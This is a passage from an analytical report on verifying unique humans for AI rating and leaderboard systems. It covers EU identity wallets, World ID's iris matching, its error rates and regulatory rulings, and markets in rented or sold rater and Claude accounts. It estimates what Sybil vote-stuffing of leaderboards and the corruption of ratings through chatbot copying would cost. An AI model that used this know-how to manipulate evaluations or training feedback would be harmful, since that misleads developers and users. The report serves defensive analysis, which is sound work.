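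This is the multiple-issuer problem again, except that the extra accounts now count as a benefit. A later Ethereum design from IPTF explicitly requires that no one source of identity be mandatory, and it blocks duplicates only within each type of source. Adler and colleagues also want more than one credential per person, but they want a limit that a site can calculate, whereas Buterin thinks a limit that everyone can calculate is itself dangerous. For ratings, the calculable limit seems more useful, because a developer has to decide how much weight one person may have. It is also doubtful that each extra identity would cost more than the last when attackers can buy other people's identities, because sellers offer those at more or less fixed prices.

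### When the issuer cheats

An issuer can also create credentials for people who don't exist. The leaderboard can't detect these fakes, because a valid proof hides the holder's identity, as it does for honest users. If the list of keys is public, outsiders can compare the number of keys with the population. That would reveal millions of false keys, but not 450 among millions of real ones. A government that wanted its national AI company to rank first could easily add that many.

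If a site accepts several issuers, people have a choice, but there are more issuers that might cheat. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and published source code. If an issuer cheats, the site can stop accepting its credentials, but this also shuts out the honest people who hold them.

Issuers can also abuse their power over honest people. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. An issuer could try to track people by signing each person's credential with a different key, so that the key identified the holder. Porcelli prevents this by having the user's software accept only the key the issuer published for everyone.

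### Why paid raters gain less

Mayrhofer and colleagues say that people can use pseudonyms only where the law doesn't require a real name. The law usually does require one for paid rating, and a rater who has already given a vendor tax details and a payment account gains little from an anonymous credential. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up button or votes on a leaderboard hasn't given those details and has more to gain.

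A credential could still help a developer recognise a paid rater who works for several of its vendors, without pooling anyone's biometric data. Each rater would use their credential to make a code from the developer's name and send it to the developer. The code would be the same whichever vendor had hired the rater, so the developer could merge the accounts without learning who the rater was. Raters would have to send their codes directly to the developer, because vendors that saw the codes could compare them and find out who was also working for a competitor.

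### What is available in 2026

The largest public effort is in the European Union. *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a digital identity wallet as an app that keeps credentials such as ID cards and driving licences in one place. Every member state must offer individuals a free one by 24 December 2026. The wallet holds a set of identity data that must be unique to the person within that country, which makes it a promising basis for a personhood credential.

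Many countries are late with their EUDI Wallets. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a vendor's tracker covering 37 jurisdictions, listed three wallets in production on 26 October 2026, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots. In tests that Biometric Update reported in April, wallets and services from different developers worked together 74% of the time, but only 44% of tests against the EU's reference software succeeded.

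The privacy technology is ahead of its deployment. Porcelli reports that a phone can produce a zero-knowledge proof from a wallet credential in under a second, without the issuer changing anything. The method, Longfellow, works on the mdoc format, which mobile driving licences also use. The published version reveals at least one detail from the document, and the EU's reference app doesn't enable the method.

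Without such proofs, a wallet can hold a batch of signed credentials and use each one once. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) explains that two websites can't link these credentials, but the issuer can easily trace them if a website shares what it received, because the issuer made every one. This method therefore fails Adler and colleagues' second requirement.

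A zero-knowledge proof does not by itself limit anyone to one account. A person with a mobile driving licence could prove a hundred times that they hold a valid one, and the website would receive a hundred proofs with nothing linking them. Limiting people to one account requires allowing each person only one pseudonym per service. The EU's wallets must be able to create a separate pseudonym for each service, but Porcelli found that the current design lets a user hold several at the same service, or delete one and get another. The EU's technical documents keep a limited pseudonym as a requirement and call it necessary in the long run, but no wallet release has one yet.

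A website that wants to query a wallet directly must also register with the authorities, under rules that apply from 24 December. Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer query wallets on behalf of all websites. It would check a person's wallet and sign a fixed number of anonymous tokens without seeing them, and a website would accept one token for each session. By Porcelli's reading of the law, the website wouldn't have to register. A small leaderboard could use such a service to confirm that each visitor had a token issued to a verified person. But until wallets limit pseudonyms, the same person could delete one, create another, collect more tokens and keep voting.

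## What has World ID shown about biometric proof of personhood?

World ID, a private system based on iris scans, aims to limit each person to one pseudonym per service, which Europe's wallets can't yet do. More than 18 million people had enrolled by July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). The project began in 2023 as Worldcoin, which gave a new cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who let a device called the Orb scan their eyes. Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded, makes the Orb, and a non-profit, the World Foundation, oversees the system.

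### From an eye to a World ID

A new user installs an app, which creates a pair of cryptographic keys on their phone, and then visits an Orb, a sphere roughly the size of a football. The Orb photographs the user's face and both irises. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter from World's whitepaper, explains how software turns the infrared images of the irises into an iris code:

1. The software labels each pixel as pupil, iris, eyelash or something else. It rejects images that are blurred or show too little of the iris.
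2. It unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, which cancels out differences in distance, pupil size and the tilt of the head.
3. It passes small filters over the rectangle. At each point, the filters produce two bits that record whether the texture there resembles a line or an edge. The finished code has more than 10,000 bits.
4. It compares the new code with every enrolled code by Hamming distance, which is the share of bits that differ.

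Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their bits, as two long series of coin tosses would. The software tries several rotations and keeps the closest match, which lowers the average distance (the fraction of bits that differ) to 0.45. Two images of the same eye usually have a distance below 0.3. In World's tests, the typical distance was 0.08 for images from one session and 0.2 for images from separate visits, often weeks apart. By the whitepaper's calculation, the chance that codes from two different eyes have a distance below 0.38 is about one in six million.

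According to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, if no enrolled iris code is too close to the user's, World adds the user's public key to a list on the Ethereum blockchain. World ID then works much like the credential of the woman in Lyon. A service receives a proof and a code, but not the user's name, iris code or public key.

World changed this part of the system in April 2026. Version 4.0 uses single-use codes so that sites can't compare them, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. A leaderboard that adopted version 4.0 would have to make sure it could still recognise someone who came back for a second account. The new version also lets people replace their keys, so those who lose a phone should no longer have to enrol again.

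### Where the images and codes go

Tools for Humanity says that the Orb holds images only in temporary memory and deletes them after the check. An encrypted copy goes to the user's phone. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that World creates no central database of individuals. World may hold no list of names, but it does need a shared record of iris codes to compare newcomers with everyone already enrolled.

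Until May 2024, World stored these codes as plain text in a database. It then split them into "secret shares", which are meaningless on their own. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and counting returns to 0 at 100, so 107 counts as 7. World could give 52 to one party, 81 to another and 74 to a third. The three shares add up to 207, which counts as 7, but any two of them reveal nothing about the secret because they fit every possible number equally well. Iris codes need a more elaborate version, in which the parties calculate with their shares and learn whether two codes match without rebuilding either one.

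Splitting the codes protects people only if the parties don't combine their shares. In the 2024 system, the parties included a subsidiary of the foundation. World pointed to contracts that penalized merging shares, but these were with that subsidiary and Tools for Humanity, two closely connected companies.

In May 2025, World moved to a new network run by outside parties. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists them as Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, KAIST in South Korea and a research centre at UC Berkeley. Neither the foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs a computer in the network, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. World told Forrester for *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* that three outside parties currently take part,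 and that both the technology and their contracts prevent them from reading or sharing the data.

The new network can make up to 50 million comparisons a second. If one comparison covers one person, searching through 18 million people takes about a third of a second, so splitting the codes no longer makes the check too slow to use.

### World ID proofs that don't need an Orb

A service that accepts World ID may be accepting a weaker proof than an iris scan. The app offers three kinds of proof, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Only Proof of Human requires an iris scan by an Orb. Proof of Presence uses a quick check on the user's phone, and Proof of Attributes confirms facts such as age or nationality from a government document. World ranks a selfie as low assurance, an official ID as medium and an Orb scan as high, as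 Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports.

A selfie alone can't show that someone hasn't already signed up, and searching everyone's selfies would work less well than searching irises because face comparison is much less accurate. A passport check does this better, except for people with two passports. World first piloted its passport option in Chile, Colombia, Malaysia and South Korea, and users could add a passport without visiting an Orb, according to Biometric Update's *World ID keeps growing with passport credential option*.

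World's older developer documentation recommends requiring an Orb whenever users have a financial incentive to sign up, such as a bonus. For a social media app, it suggests that checking for a unique device may be enough. By that standard, a data vendor should require the Orb for paid raters. A device check may be too weak for a leaderboard, even though a leaderboard might look more like the social media app, because some visitors may have bet thousands of dollars on the result and could get past the check with a second phone.

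The Orb proof shows that a phone holds the credential of someone who once visited an Orb, but not that this person is holding the phone now. World has described a stronger level, "Orb+", that would also check whether the user is the rightful holder.

### Why a large database needs very low error rates

As with a face search at a data vendor, the chance that a search of an iris database wrongly refuses an honest newcomer grows with the number of people enrolled. That chance is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the number enrolled. With 10 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly refuse about 1% of honest newcomers if f were one in a billion, and almost all of them if f were one in a million.

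The chance of a missed match, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many other people have enrolled. When someone returns for a second World ID, only a match with their own earlier record can show that they have already enrolled.

World can trade false matches for missed matches by choosing how to combine the results from the two eyes. For one eye, let f be the false match rate and q the rate of missed true matches. If a match in either eye is enough to refuse someone, the false match rate is about 2f and the miss rate is q². If both eyes have to match, the false match rate falls to f² and the miss rate rises to about 2q. These formulas assume that errors in the two eyes are independent.

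The whitepaper uses three sets of one-eye error rates. One is World's cautious early estimate for use outdoors. The others come from John Daugman, who introduced iris codes in 1993, and from software by the Japanese company NEC. The table applies all three sets to a database of 18 million people.

| One-eye error rates | Newcomer wrongly refused if either eye can match | Newcomer wrongly refused if both eyes must match | Returning person missed if both eyes must match |
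|---|---|---|---|
| World's early estimate (f = 1 in 1 million, q = 0.5%) | Almost certain | 1 in 56,000 | 1% |
| Daugman (f = 1.1 in 10 million, q = 0.014%) | 98% | 1 in 4.6 million | 0.03% |
| NEC (f = 1 in 100 million, q = 4.5%) | 30% | 1 in 560 million | 9% |

The either-eye rule fails at this size even with excellent software. The whitepaper reaches the same conclusion and says that a system for billions of people has to require a match in both eyes. Requiring both makes it slightly easier to get an extra World ID. At a miss rate of 1%, someone would need about 100 Orb visits, on average, to get one. At Daugman's rates, which the whitepaper says World's software had roughly reached, they would need more than 3,500.

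The gambler who needs 450 accounts wouldn't get them this way. But these miss rates are for people who look into the camera normally, and someone who wants the software to miss them may squint or wear patterned contact lenses. The image checks should reject some of these attempts, but the published rates don't measure how many.

Deduplication also can't detect invented people. If someone could feed artificial iris images into a genuine Orb, each new code would look like a new person. Forrester lists hacking among its concerns about iris scanning, and World answers that it designed the Orb to work even when users are malicious. Physical control of the devices matters more as World places Orbs in clients' offices and sends them to groups on request.

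### How strong is the evidence on errors?

World's whitepaper gives a false match rate of one in 40 trillion. If that is right, a newcomer to a database of 18 million people has about a one in two million chance of being wrongly refused, and World would have wrongly refused about four people while enrolling those 18 million. With eight billion people enrolled, a newcomer's chance would rise to about one in 5,000, and World would have wrongly refused roughly 800,000 people in total.

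World tested its software on 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people, chosen to vary in age, ethnicity, eye colour and eye disease. The software classified every pair correctly. That is a good result, but the test was too small to measure a false match rate of one in 40 trillion. Even if all 2.5 million pairs had been independent comparisons between strangers, a test with no errors would only rule out rates above about one in 800,000. At that rate, almost nobody could join a database of 18 million people without being falsely matched to someone already in it. The pairs also weren't independent, since 303 people can form only about 46,000 different pairs.

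World seems to have calculated its headline figure of one in 40 trillion by squaring the error rate for a single eye. The whitepaper puts the chance that two different eyes fall below a distance of 0.38 at 1.6 × 10^−7, and the square of that is about one in 40 trillion. World doesn't say this, but the match is hard to explain otherwise. Squaring gives the correct rate for the both-eyes rule only if the two eyes are independent. Poor lighting or a faulty camera could affect both eyes at once, so the true rate may be higher.

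Outside evidence supports the general method. Daugman compared 632,500 iris images with one another, using images from a border-control programme in the Middle East that covered 152 nationalities. In 200 billion comparisons, the false match rate was below one in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. This is much stronger evidence than a test on 303 people, although it comes from Daugman's own software and different cameras.

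NIST's evaluations show that software set to allow very few false matches can miss some true ones. In a 2018 report, NIST found that the best one-to-one software missed 0.57% of true matches when it allowed one false match in 100,000. NIST's *IREX 10* (2026) is an ongoing test of software that searches a database for an iris. A good result there would be better evidence than a company's own figures, but it would reveal little about the Orb's camera or how well the device detects fake eyes.

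World has also tested its open-source iris software on public datasets. *IRIS Performance Card* reports that the software did at least as well as the commercial software in a 2005 competition and missed fewer matches than several other open-source programs. Matching 2005 products is a low bar. Least Authority's *Worldcoin MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Final Audit Report* is an outside review of the security of the system that compares the split codes. It does not cover the accuracy of the comparison.

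World's growth is some evidence that its false match rate is low. If the rate were anywhere near one in a million, enrolment would have stopped long before reaching 18 million users. Growth doesn't reveal missed matches, though, because a cheat who gets a second World ID is counted as another user. World could estimate the miss rate by inviting a random sample of users back to an Orb and counting how many the system failed to recognise. If an outside auditor ran the test, a developer could use the result to decide how far to trust a World ID.

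Improving the software that generates iris codes doesn't correct the codes already stored. When World introduces a new type of code, it can check newcomers against the old codes with the old method and against the new codes with the new one, but the old method's errors persist as long as the old codes are in use. Replacing those codes requires the original images, which World now leaves on users' phones for privacy, so each user would have to cooperate or return to an Orb.

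### Who uses World ID?

World reported nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries in March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026). Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives the April figure as 17.9 million, with about 1.1 million of them in North America. Growth seems to have been slow this year, since the July figure was "more than 18 million", although all of these figures are rounded and come from World itself. About one person in 450 worldwide has enrolled, so a leaderboard that required an Orb scan now would turn away most of its visitors.

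World also said in July that people had used their proofs more than 475 million times, or about 26 times each on average. Earlier counts conflict. World's April release, *The New World ID* (Worldcoin Foundation, 2026), gives more than 450 million, but Biometric Update reported 150 million from the launch event.

The best-known new use is on video calls. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that World ID for Zoom became available to business customers in October. It compares the face image the Orb took at enrolment, a live selfie and frames from the call. If all three match, a badge appears on the person's video for 24 hours, or for up to 30 days if the employer prefers. The match shows that the person on the call is the one who enrolled, and has little to do with uniqueness. This makes it closer to what a data vendor needs to know at the start of a rater's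 shift.

World is also trying to sell to banks and investment firms. Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds are among the first partners for the Zoom product, and some financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. Torpey notes that Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm had also bought WLD tokens, so their interest is weak evidence of demand from ordinary customers. World named no bank as a customer when it announced its products for banks.

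The use of World ID closest to rating AI systems involves AI agents, programs that act online for a person. World's AgentKit lets an agent carry proof that a verified human is behind it. World and the identity company Okta are working on tools that could limit how much agent traffic each person generates or stop people from claiming a free trial twice. A leaderboard needs the same kind of limit on votes. But if voters could delegate their World ID to agents, the votes might reflect the agents' opinions rather than the voters', even with only one vote per person.

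World's April release named Docusign, Okta, Tinder, Vercel and Zoom as partners, along with a rock band that will reserve concert tickets for verified humans. None of them collects preference data. OpenAI shares a co-founder with World, and World used OpenAI's "dots" as an example of an agent in an October post, but World announced no partnership or integration with OpenAI. World's record therefore provides no direct evidence of how requiring Orb verification would affect the number of raters or the quality of their ratings.

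World charges apps a fee to confirm that users are human. A free leaderboard would have to pay that fee for every honest visitor, though it could pay less by checking only people whose votes might change the ranking.

### Can people delete an iris code?

European regulators have pressed World hardest on deleting data. Spain blocked the project in March 2024, and later that month Portugal ordered it to stop collecting data. The main European decision came from BayLDA, the regulator in Bavaria, where World has its European subsidiary. BayLDA opened its investigation in April 2023, coordinated the outcome with other European regulators, and announced the decision in December 2024 in *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation*.

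In the full text, the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025) reprimanded the foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. It ordered the foundation to:

- erase the iris codes and secret shares it had collected through its European business up to 13 December 2024
- obtain explicit consent before keeping or comparing such data in future
- give users a way to have their data erased
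- stop the comparisons until it had met the last two conditions

The order applied well beyond Germany. It required World to delete all the data it had collected in Spain, according to Escudé Macià (2024), in *Iris-scanning crypto project Worldcoin ordered to delete all collected data*. World faces penalties totaling €440,000 if it ignores every part of the order. This is small for a project that raised $52.5 million in 2026, but the authority also kept the right to impose fines.

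World argued that iris codes weren't personal data, because nothing linked them to a name and it used them to establish that someone was a unique person, not to identify them. It also said that outsiders couldn't recreate a code without an Orb and its "proprietary, non-public" algorithm. That claim is hard to reconcile with World's product chief, Tiago Sada, telling Fortune in 2026 that everything was open source and auditable. World may have published more of its software in the meantime, but if so, secrecy no longer protects the codes.

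The authority's orders covered the secret shares as well as the original codes, so splitting the data didn't satisfy it. World appealed and said that the decision concerned outdated technology and that it had already deleted the old codes, according to Coinspeaker's *German Regulator Orders World App to Delete All Biometric Data, Firm Appeals*. The deadlines for complying with the orders start when the decision becomes final. The shares moved to outside parties in 2025, after the decision, which addresses the concern about who holds them better than the demand for deletion.

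World's strongest objection was that a system based on consent would "fatally defeat" its purpose, and it has a point. If World erases every trace of someone's iris code, it can't recognise that person when they return. They could enrol again and escape bans and voting limits, much as someone could by claiming to have lost a phone and getting a new secret.

The loophole is slow to exploit because each new identity requires a deletion request and another trip to an Orb. World could make it slower by adding a waiting period before re-enrolment, but it would have to keep the code until the period ended to enforce it. A few people each gaining an extra account a year is a minor problem for a rating site, but it would be more serious for a system that paid every new member.

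### Did tokens buy people's consent?

Other authorities objected to World giving people its WLD tokens to enrol. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country, because World had induced people to consent by giving them WLD. The Philippines' privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order that October and called the tokens "undue influence" that made consent invalid. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had stopped the scanning in May 2024 for a different reason, finding the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Indonesia suspended the project in 2025. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* also lists Brazil and South Korea among the places that have banned World or taken enforcement action.

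World describes enrolment as voluntary, and Sada says people understand that they don't have to give their photos to Altman or anyone else at the company. World now talks less about its token, which has lost about 95% of its peak value, and more about how useful the ID is. But World still offers incentives. In April it offered verified Tinder users five free "Boosts", a paid feature that shows a profile to more people.

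The reasoning in Kenya and the Philippines could cause trouble for data vendors. If a small gift of cryptocurrency can make consent invalid, a vendor that offers work only to people who scan their irises may have an even weaker claim to valid consent, because a rater who refuses can lose their whole income. Vendors could reduce that risk by letting raters choose another check, such as a passport.

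Some of the complaints from European users concerned the protection of minors. BayLDA left these out of its 2024 decision to handle them in separate proceedings. A proof of uniqueness doesn't show how old someone is, so a site that wants only adult raters would also need World's document-based proof of age.

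## What stops a verified person from selling or renting out an account?

A stricter identity check at sign-up makes forgery harder, but it can't detect renting, because everything in the application is true. The passport is real, the face at the camera belongs to its owner, and the owner has no other account. Somebody else starts doing the ratings only after the platform has approved the account. A stricter check may even make the account more valuable, because the platform has more reason to trust it.

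### What a willing person charges

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging a personhood system by what an attacker pays for each additional identity. Ideally, the first identity would be free and any others would have infinite cost. If real people will lend their identities, the cost is finite and consists of the fee the verified person accepts plus the broker's cost of finding and managing that person. The fee depends on what the person could otherwise earn, how much trouble they expect to get into, and whether they understand what they are handing over, and it has little to do with the quality of the cameras or the cryptography.

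A site that accepts verified people from every country lets brokers recruit where earnings are lowest. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, estimate median earnings at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 an hour in Indonesia. At the Indonesian rate, 15 minutes of someone's time is worth 18 cents. The real price of an account must be higher, because few people would scan their passport for a stranger for that amount, and the broker also has to travel and recruit. It could still be well below the $150 that a forged account might cost if each forgery cost $15 and one in ten passed.

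Accounts for paid raters work differently because they bring in a wage that two people can share. Suppose an account earns $15 an hour and its owner keeps 60%. The person doing the work gets $6 an hour, which may be more than any local job pays, and the owner gets $9 an hour without doing anything. Both gain, so neither has a reason to report the other.

### The market in Outlier accounts

AlgorithmWatch's reporters started the Spanish application and tried to buy an account. They also posed as a Romanian account owner and used a Facebook group to advertise for "taskers", people who would work on the account for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya responded, and a man in India instead offered access to an Indian account for $25.

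The reporters themselves found open advertisements for accounts at Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific, and a WhatsApp group for buyers and sellers with about 1,000 members. They paid for the $70 account but never received it. Two taskers sent images of Canadian and Italian accounts they said they had worked on, one of them with dates and project names.

The rest is what people in the market told the reporters. The contact who began the Spanish application said he got ten accounts a day ready for work. The 50% share came from the tasker with the Canadian account, and the reporters themselves offered the 40% share, so neither shows what taskers usually get. The man who reported 40 blocked accounts also called himself a project lead at Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, although Remotasks had left Kenya in March 2024. All of these people in the market were looking for business, so they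 had reason to exaggerate.

The asking prices are also suspicious. A $70 account that really earned $35 an hour would pay for itself in two hours, so the seller would do better to rent it out. Either such accounts don't last, or they come with little work, or the seller had no account to sell. The $25 price for an Indian account is more plausible, because AlgorithmWatch found little interest in accounts that pay Indian rates.

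AlgorithmWatch suggests that some account managers and taskers may belong to criminal networks, but the evidence is limited to the failed purchase and an invitation to join a credit card fraud. Some sharing is more innocent. The reporters note that family members may take turns on one account, and a gig work specialist told them that some couriers lend theirs to undocumented friends for free. Remotasks' departure left many experienced raters in Kenya without a legitimate way to do work they already knew. If one of them used someone else's account, a developer might get careful ratings but attribute them to the wrong person and country.

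Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it uses identity checks and monitoring, promptly investigates flagged accounts, and deactivates them where necessary. It did not answer the reporters' question about whether outsiders working on other people's accounts could see clients' sensitive material. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the company had begun banning significantly more people and was investigating the Facebook groups.

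### Claude accounts in other people's names

Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. In October 2026, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* described brokers who resell access to users in China. When Anthropic asks for identification, these customers need someone from a country it serves.

Antipov relays two reports about where such people might come from. The Indonesian outlet Tirto described a viral post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, whose author claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra and offered villagers there cash to complete identity checks so that he could resell the accounts. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts registered to Indonesians, priced at 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $340 at seven yuan to the dollar). The sellers did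 not guarantee the accounts against later bans.

The price varied with the subscription plan, so much of the difference between 350 and 2,400 yuan probably reflects the plan rather than the identity. The cheapest offer is the best guide to how much an identity adds to the price, and even that offer must include the seller's profit. At $50 each, the 20 accounts needed for the MIT attack under a ten-rating limit would cost $1,000, a third of the $3,000 estimated for forged ones.

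HK01's advertisements don't prove that anyone bought an account, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of completed sales linked to the viral post. Earlier that month, Bhyllabus l'énigme's blog post *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed the village story. It also describes an older, equally unconfirmed scheme, in which an Indonesian share-trading app gave each new user free shares worth 100,000 rupiah (about $6). People reportedly signed up poor villagers, sold the shares and gave the villagers rice. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026), citing the Telegram channel Baza, reports a similar trade in Russia, where Claude users are verified with the documents of people from other former Soviet states.

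The buyers in these stories want to use Claude, not to influence its training. Their thumbs-up clicks would be sincere, although a developer might record them as Indonesian. But a seller has no reason to ask what an account is for, and some customers operate on a large scale. Yuan Xinyue (2026), in *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude account bans, reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, each a chance to give feedback. It isn't clear whether any of those accounts had passed an identity check.

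The platform also earns money from accounts like these until it closes them. According to Yuan, Anthropic reported in its prospectus that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. That is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion of about $33 billion. Rented accounts may be a small part of this, but enforcing the rules strictly means giving up some income.

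### World IDs for sale

Iris scans haven't prevented this trade either. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a May 2023 CoinDesk report about sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites who offered World App verifications obtained from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. A Blockworks article that July mentioned allegations that a World ID had sold for $30. These reports are more than three years old and rest partly on social media posts. They show that people advertised World IDs, but not how many were sold.

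| Account | Reported price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Outlier account | $25 | An offer to AlgorithmWatch's reporters |
| Outlier account said to pay $35 an hour | $70 | Reporters paid $100 and received nothing |
| Claude account registered to an Indonesian | 350–2,400 yuan, depending on the plan | Advertisements found by HK01 |
| World ID | $30 | Allegations from 2023 |

At $30 each, 450 World IDs would cost $13,500, more than the gambler could win by moving a model to first place. World ID therefore does better than a phone check here. However, $30 is only about 1.4 times the gambler's break-even price of $21, and a bulk buyer might get a discount.

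A buyer also risks losing the account, because the seller may be able to return to an Orb and have the World ID reissued. The version of World's whitepaper that Ohlhaver and colleagues examined described this process, although World had not yet implemented it in December 2023. The new version of World ID lets people replace their keys, which should make a purchased ID even less reliable. A buyer can avoid the risk by paying the owner regularly, which gives the owner a reason to leave the account alone. Idena, a much smaller system, is an example of what can happen when buyers pay owners regularly.

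### How 23 operators took over 40% of Idena

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, tried to give every person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards without using documents or biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles called FLIPs. Each puzzle was a set of pictures that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Bots couldn't pass during the period Ohlhaver and colleagues studied, which ended in May 2022. By their anecdotal estimate, one person could keep up at most two accounts, or very rarely three, because everyone took the test at once.

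Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts by locking 20% of each account's earnings as a deposit. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the deposit, but doing so destroyed the account. A seller who had kept a copy of the key could therefore take the money after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing. The deposit grew as the account aged, which made older accounts riskier to buy.

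Operators responded by hiring people to solve the puzzles instead of buying their accounts. The operators kept the secret keys and collected the rewards. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people who would take part for pay in local currency. Some participants used altered software that hid the key from them, so they may not have known they had an account to control.

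In March 2021, Idena let accounts join openly declared pools, which made the operators easier to study. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for two signs that an operator held the members' keys. One was that many accounts joined or left a pool at the same time or one after another, which suggests automation. The other was that the accounts' money flowed to the operator. All 31 pools showed evidence of both, with minor exceptions. The researchers counted pools that sent money to one another as a single operator, which left 23 operators.

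By May 2022, those 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts. The network had peaked at 15,778 accounts in April, so the 23 operators averaged about 270 each. Their true share may have been higher, because the researchers did not examine another 84 pools with 15 to 100 accounts each, which held 21.5% of the network.

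Nobody measured what operators paid the participants. The rewards from one account ranged from $1.60 to $98 per period, with a median of $14. At the median wages the researchers used, 15 minutes of work would have cost an operator 18 cents in Indonesia or 55 cents in Russia. An operator who paid those rates would have kept almost all of a $14 reward, but some operators may have paid much more. One Egyptian operator shared images of children solving the puzzles, and it isn't clear whether anyone paid them.

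Some participants may have given up their keys willingly, much as investors let a broker hold their shares. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this unlikely for most of the large pools. If thousands of people had knowingly given up control of their money, some should have complained when operators shortchanged them, but the researchers found no such complaints in Idena's forums. Operators who controlled about 14% of the network also admitted to paying people for the puzzles. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than the admissions, since people who couldn't read the forum's language wouldn't have complained there. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman held its tokens, but the findings are unfavorable to the project.

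Idena's rewards also give a rough limit on what an operator could afford to pay each participant. If 450 people would each lend an account for $14, the gambler could hire them for $6,300 and still profit, as long as recruiting them cost less than about $3,200. Hiring them at $2 each would cost $900. Finding that many people might take time, but one of Idena's networks added more than 500 accounts in a single period in May 2022.

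### When a verified person lets a chatbot answer

A verified person can also keep the account and have software do the work. This costs almost nothing, needs no accomplice and passes every identity check, including one done while the person is at the keyboard. Some Scale AI contractors on the Google project submitted machine-written reasoning, and many of them were still paid. Prolific screens for misuse of AI when people join, but that can't show how they will work six months later.

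Chatbot use is harder to detect in ratings than in essays. A written answer may contain phrases that chatbots overuse, but a choice between two responses is a single click, with no wording to check. A good chatbot will also usually answer test questions with known answers correctly.

Raters who copy the same chatbot can do harm similar to a Sybil attack, even if every account belongs to a different person. Suppose a developer asks five raters about each pair of answers and goes with the majority, and 30% of raters copy the same chatbot. In about one comparison in six, at least three of the five will be copying it, so its output will determine the result, though the developer believes it has collected five people's opinions. If the chatbot also wrote one of the two answers, its output may be biased toward that answer.

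A vendor could look for raters whose choices match a chatbot's too often. If an honest rater agrees with the chatbot 75% of the time and a copier 95% of the time, the vendor could flag anyone with at least 88 matches in 100 comparisons. It would wrongly flag about one honest rater in 1,000 and miss one or two copiers in 1,000. With only ten comparisons, a threshold of nine matches would catch 91% of copiers but also flag 24% of honest raters. A strict limit on ratings per account makes it expensive to use many accounts, but it also makes copiers harder to identify because the vendor has fewer comparisons to check for each account.

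Real raters vary more than this example assumes. Someone who shares the chatbot's taste would seem to be copying its answers, and discarding their ratings would bias the data towards people who disagree with chatbots. A high match rate is therefore a better reason to ask a rater to explain a few choices on a live call than to ban them.

### Asking for the face again

Repeated face checks mainly prevent outright sales, because the buyer can't pass the next check without the seller. They do less against renting. If an owner values their time at $15 an hour, a two-minute weekly scan takes 50 cents' worth of it, while renting the account to someone who works 20 hours a week brings in $180 if the owner gets $9 for each hour. Idena required its members to appear in person at a fixed time every few weeks, and operators paid them to do so.

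The timing of scans matters more than their number. If the platform requests a scan at a random moment while someone is rating, and allows only a minute or two to complete it, an honest rater is already at the screen. The owner of a rented account may be asleep in Toronto while a tasker works in Nairobi. To pass, the owner would have to stay available for the whole shift, which removes much of the appeal of earning money without working.

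Honest raters would lose some time and privacy, and a few would lose access by mistake. If each scan wrongly rejects one genuine person in 100, the highest rate that NIST allows, a rater who takes one scan a week has about a 41% chance of being wrongly rejected at least once in a year. Allowing a second try would cut that to about 0.5% if the errors were independent, but they often won't be, because a poor camera or dark room would affect both tries.

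A platform can also tie an account to one phone by storing the account's key in a part of the phone where it can't be copied. A seller would then have to hand over the phone or approve every login. This raises the price by at least the cost of a cheap phone and makes it awkward for a buyer on another continent to use the account. But honest people lose and break phones, and a seller could use any recovery process meant for them to move the account to a buyer's phone. People who share a phone with their family may not be able to take part.

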